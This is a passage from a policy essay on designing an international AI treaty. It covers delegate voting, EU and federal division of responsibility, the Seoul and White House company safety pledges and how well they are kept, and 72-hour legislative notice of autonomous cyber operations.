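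This matters more in a small body. Suppose the United States and China are the only members, with four votes each, and a rule needs six of the eight. A rule that China's leadership opposes can't pass, because all four Chinese delegates vote against it. But if China, American developers and their staff all support a rule, the American government can't stop it with its two votes. The United States would lose its veto by letting its firms and workers choose their own delegates.

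The treaty could also require a majority of governments, which would restore the American veto. Alternatively, it could give developers and staff the right to see drafts, speak and file complaints, but not to vote. Both governments would accept that more easily, and it would still record some disagreements, though probably few from China.

### Who answers for what in the European Union

The EU and its member countries can join the same treaty while holding different powers. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention requires an organisation like the EU to declare which of the treaty's subjects its members have given it power over. The members keep power over any subject the declaration leaves out. When the EU's predecessor joined in 1998, it declared that it alone had power over conserving fish stocks, and that it shared power over other subjects, such as marine pollution, with its members.

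The declaration shows other parties whom to hold responsible. In 2015 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised a group of West African states on illegal fishing by foreign vessels. It said that if an organisation such as the EU has exclusive power over fishing, the organisation may be liable for failing to control a vessel, and the country whose flag the vessel flies is not liable.

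Under an AI treaty, the EU could declare itself responsible for commercial models, because its AI Office enforces the EU's rules on the most capable ones. Member states would be responsible for purely military systems, which the EU's AI Act excludes. If a French army laboratory exceeded a compute threshold, other parties would raise it with the French government.

The EU and a member state could use the division to avoid responsibility for a training run with two purposes. Suppose a company in Paris trains one model for both its customers and the French defence ministry. The EU could say that defence is France's responsibility, while France could say that the AI Act covers the company. The Law of the Sea Convention handles this well by letting any party ask who is responsible. If the EU and its member don't answer within a reasonable time, or contradict each other, both are liable for the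 whole breach. An AI treaty could set that time at five days, the deadline in Scher and colleagues' draft for a state to explain a suspected breach.

Declarations also go out of date. The 1998 declaration was still in place years after the Lisbon Treaty rearranged the EU's powers in 2009.

A single country could file a similar list of its own offices. The United States might name the Commerce Department for private data centres, the Energy Department for national laboratories and the Pentagon for military sites. China would then know which department to call after an incident. The list wouldn't divide legal responsibility, because all three departments are part of the same state.

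### When provinces hold the power

The ILO's constitution also limits a central government's duties in provincial matters, but its federal clause requires more than the World Heritage Convention's. If a federal government considers a convention better suited to provincial action, it must refer the text to the provinces within 18 months, consult them and report on what they do, but it doesn't need their agreement. The Council of Europe's AI convention lets a federal state claim reduced duties when it joins.

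A federal clause clarifies responsibility if it leads each province to state publicly whether it has adopted the rules. But if the central government decides for itself which subjects are provincial, it can use the clause to avoid its obligations. In the United States, a federal clause on AI would mostly excuse Congress for not using its power to carry out treaties in areas that otherwise belong to the states.

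The World Trade Organization's agreement on government purchasing is a better model, because it lists by name the state and provincial governments it covers. Thirty-seven American states are on the list, and foreign companies have no right under the agreement to bid for contracts with the other thirteen. An AI treaty could similarly allow chip exports only to data centres in listed provinces. A province that stayed off the list to avoid inspections would lose access to those exports, although chips are easy to move within a country.

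### What companies promised in Seoul

In July 2023 President Biden obtained voluntary safety pledges from several American developers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced a wider set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text and lists sixteen signatories, including OpenAI, Google, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu. The number later rose to twenty.

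Each company promised to set thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable, and promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

The promise to publish is the easiest to check. A month after the French summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven companies that had published a framework, though xAI's was a draft. By November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese firms, still had no published framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

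The published frameworks are mostly weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent. Low scores are partly expected in a young field. But many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or don't make clear who makes the final decision, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has kept its word.

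The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they are open about it and give reasons. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of the frameworks to check whether they had been. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts did not clearly identify 64 per cent of the material changes, or 30 per cent on a more generous reading, and they left out weakenings more often than strengthenings. A language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the documents independently, so the exact figures are less certain than the general pattern.

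Anthropic has usually been more open, publishing marked-up copies that show every edit. But its February 2026 policy makes delay depend partly on what competitors do. The Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks exceed the thresholds has no exception for competition. Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, as the Seoul text requires, and nobody has the authority to rule on whether it broke the promise.

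The Seoul commitments have no inspectors, penalties or complaints procedure. Any force they have comes from domestic law. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to justify any material change to their published frameworks within 30 days. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must send each update to the AI Office. Zhu wants such rules to require a list of every changed commitment, since a company can justify a revision in general terms without revealing what it removed.

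### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board would receive all the reports. The accord therefore gives formal roles to several groups inside and outside the firm, whereas the Seoul text mostly left each company to arrange these roles itself.

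The accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding". It provides for no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord does not require it to publish the findings or send them to officials. A plan for the companies to meet regularly and set standards may also raise antitrust problems, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Plaintiffs had already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

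On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The White House announced no penalty for missing these dates.

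If a company broke its Seoul or White House pledge, another country would have no formal way to complain. A treaty could fix this by attaching the companies' signed pledges and requiring each party to make them enforceable in its own courts. The company would then be legally bound to keep its pledge, and its home state would have to answer to the other parties if the courts did nothing.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) want the public to know which person inside a company made each important decision. They think a company's account of its controls should include a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a power to stop, which someone has used or tested. The White House milestones include dates but none of the other three.

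Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers record each consequential decision before acting on it, including who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. An outside supervisor would see the full record. The public would see a summary that names the decision-maker but not the objectors, so that junior staff could object safely. The supervisor would eventually have the power to stop the work, first by contract and then by law, but for now they ask companies only to publish. The proposal is untested, and a company could write a flattering record. Honest records, though, would help investigators establish who had approved a forbidden training run.

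### Telling legislators within 72 hours

Malik and colleagues, whose framework for attributing cyber operations was discussed earlier, would also give legislators a formal place. A government would have to notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous cyber system that could affect civilian infrastructure. It would have to confirm that it had established who was responsible for the deployment and had weighed likely civilian harm against the military purpose. It would also have to identify the range of targets and foreseeable side effects, but not hand over the underlying evidence.

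The committee could then privately question the technical staff who had reviewed the deployment. This would make lying harder than it is in a written notice, because several people would have to keep up a false story through repeated questioning. The committee would publish its findings with the secrets removed.

Most of these committees could not lawfully receive such a notice today. Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six democracies and concluded that at most one could, because the laws that give committees access to secrets often bar them from hearing about particular operations.

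| Country | Legal access to secrets | Obstacle to a 72-hour notice |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | The intelligence committees hear about covert action but not military cyber operations |
| United Kingdom | Yes | The committee can't normally examine an operation in progress |
| Australia | Yes | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |
| France | Yes | The law excludes current operations and the instructions behind them |
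| Germany | Yes, but the government may refuse | The committee oversees the intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units |
| India | No | The defence committee has no legal right to secret briefings |

The restrictions are deliberate, since governments agreed to share secrets on the understanding that legislators wouldn't interfere with operations in progress. The British restriction is looser than Malik and colleagues suggest. The same law lets the committee consider information that the agencies volunteer or a matter that the prime minister refers to it, though in both cases the government decides what the committee hears.

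American law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, such as one to kill or capture a particular person, but requires briefings on offensive cyber operations only once a quarter. Congress could therefore adopt much of the proposal by amending an existing law.

Malik and colleagues take Canada as their model for reform. A Canadian minister can block a review that would harm an ongoing operation, but must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to notify the committee at the start. They want that duty to begin when the government authorises the system, because otherwise the government could avoid notifying anyone by never completing its internal review.

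The notice might still arrive after a fast operation had finished. China has no comparable committee, so the reform would constrain only democracies. The comparison also rests on the researchers' own reading of the statutes. They had a language model code the same bodies three times. Its coding also showed only one body qualifying, but its entries matched theirs exactly in 53 per cent of cases.

Each country can make these changes in its own law, without a treaty. The changes could also help the other parties to an AI agreement. If a committee confirmed that it had received notice of an operation, those parties would know that the government had authorised it. If the committee had received no notice, either the government had broken its own law or someone had acted without permission.

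### Objections and replies

Governments may object to outside rules on who speaks for their firms, workers or provinces, but 187 states, including China, accepted the ILO's rule on choosing delegates when they joined. They may have accepted it easily because the ILO's conference rarely rejects a delegate. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, argues that the United States sees no reason to constrain its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China can't accept outside access to confidential models and training. Speaking rights and notice to a country's own legislature require neither treaty limits on industry nor outside access, so they have better prospects than voting rights.

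Firms might capture an institution that gave them seats. They already have far more money and technical knowledge than their regulators. Chatham House reports that the digital industry spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, and that Britain's initial £100 million for its AI Safety Institute, meant to cover two years, was less than the major private developers spend in a week. Firms exert much of their influence in private, whereas a delegate has to speak and vote on the record. Under the ILO's rules, employers can block a convention only if about one in six government delegates joins them. But voting rules don't help a government delegate who relies on developers to explain the technical text, so delegates would also need independent advisers.

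A state might also use representation to avoid responsibility, by blaming a breach on a developer that had signed in its own name. The treaty can prevent this by stating that a company's signature supplements the state's duties without replacing any of them. ILO conventions already keep responsibility with the state, because they bind only the state, however its employers and workers voted.

It is harder to stop outsiders from exploiting divisions that a treaty makes visible. China could offer an American developer access to the Chinese market in return for the support of the developer's delegate, while the United States would have little to gain from courting a delegate chosen by the Communist Party. Many American divisions are already public, as Bessent and Lutnick showed, so formal seats might reveal little new, but they would give a foreign government a specific vote to pursue. Publishing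 delegates' positions only after a decision would make the delegates harder to target during negotiations, though a determined intelligence service could probably discover those positions earlier.

More participants usually mean slower decisions. The ILO normally discusses a convention at two annual conferences before adopting it, while a large cluster could exceed the compute limit in Scher and colleagues' draft in little more than a day. An AI treaty could require votes only for making rules and let officials handle emergencies. Amending the rules could also be faster than adopting a new treaty. Under the ILO's Maritime Labour Convention, delegates of governments, shipowners and seafarers can amend the technical standards. The amendments take effect unless more than 40 per cent of the ratifying states, with at least 40 per cent of the shipping tonnage, object within a set period, normally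 two years. An AI treaty could lower its compute threshold in the same way, but it would need a much shorter objection period.
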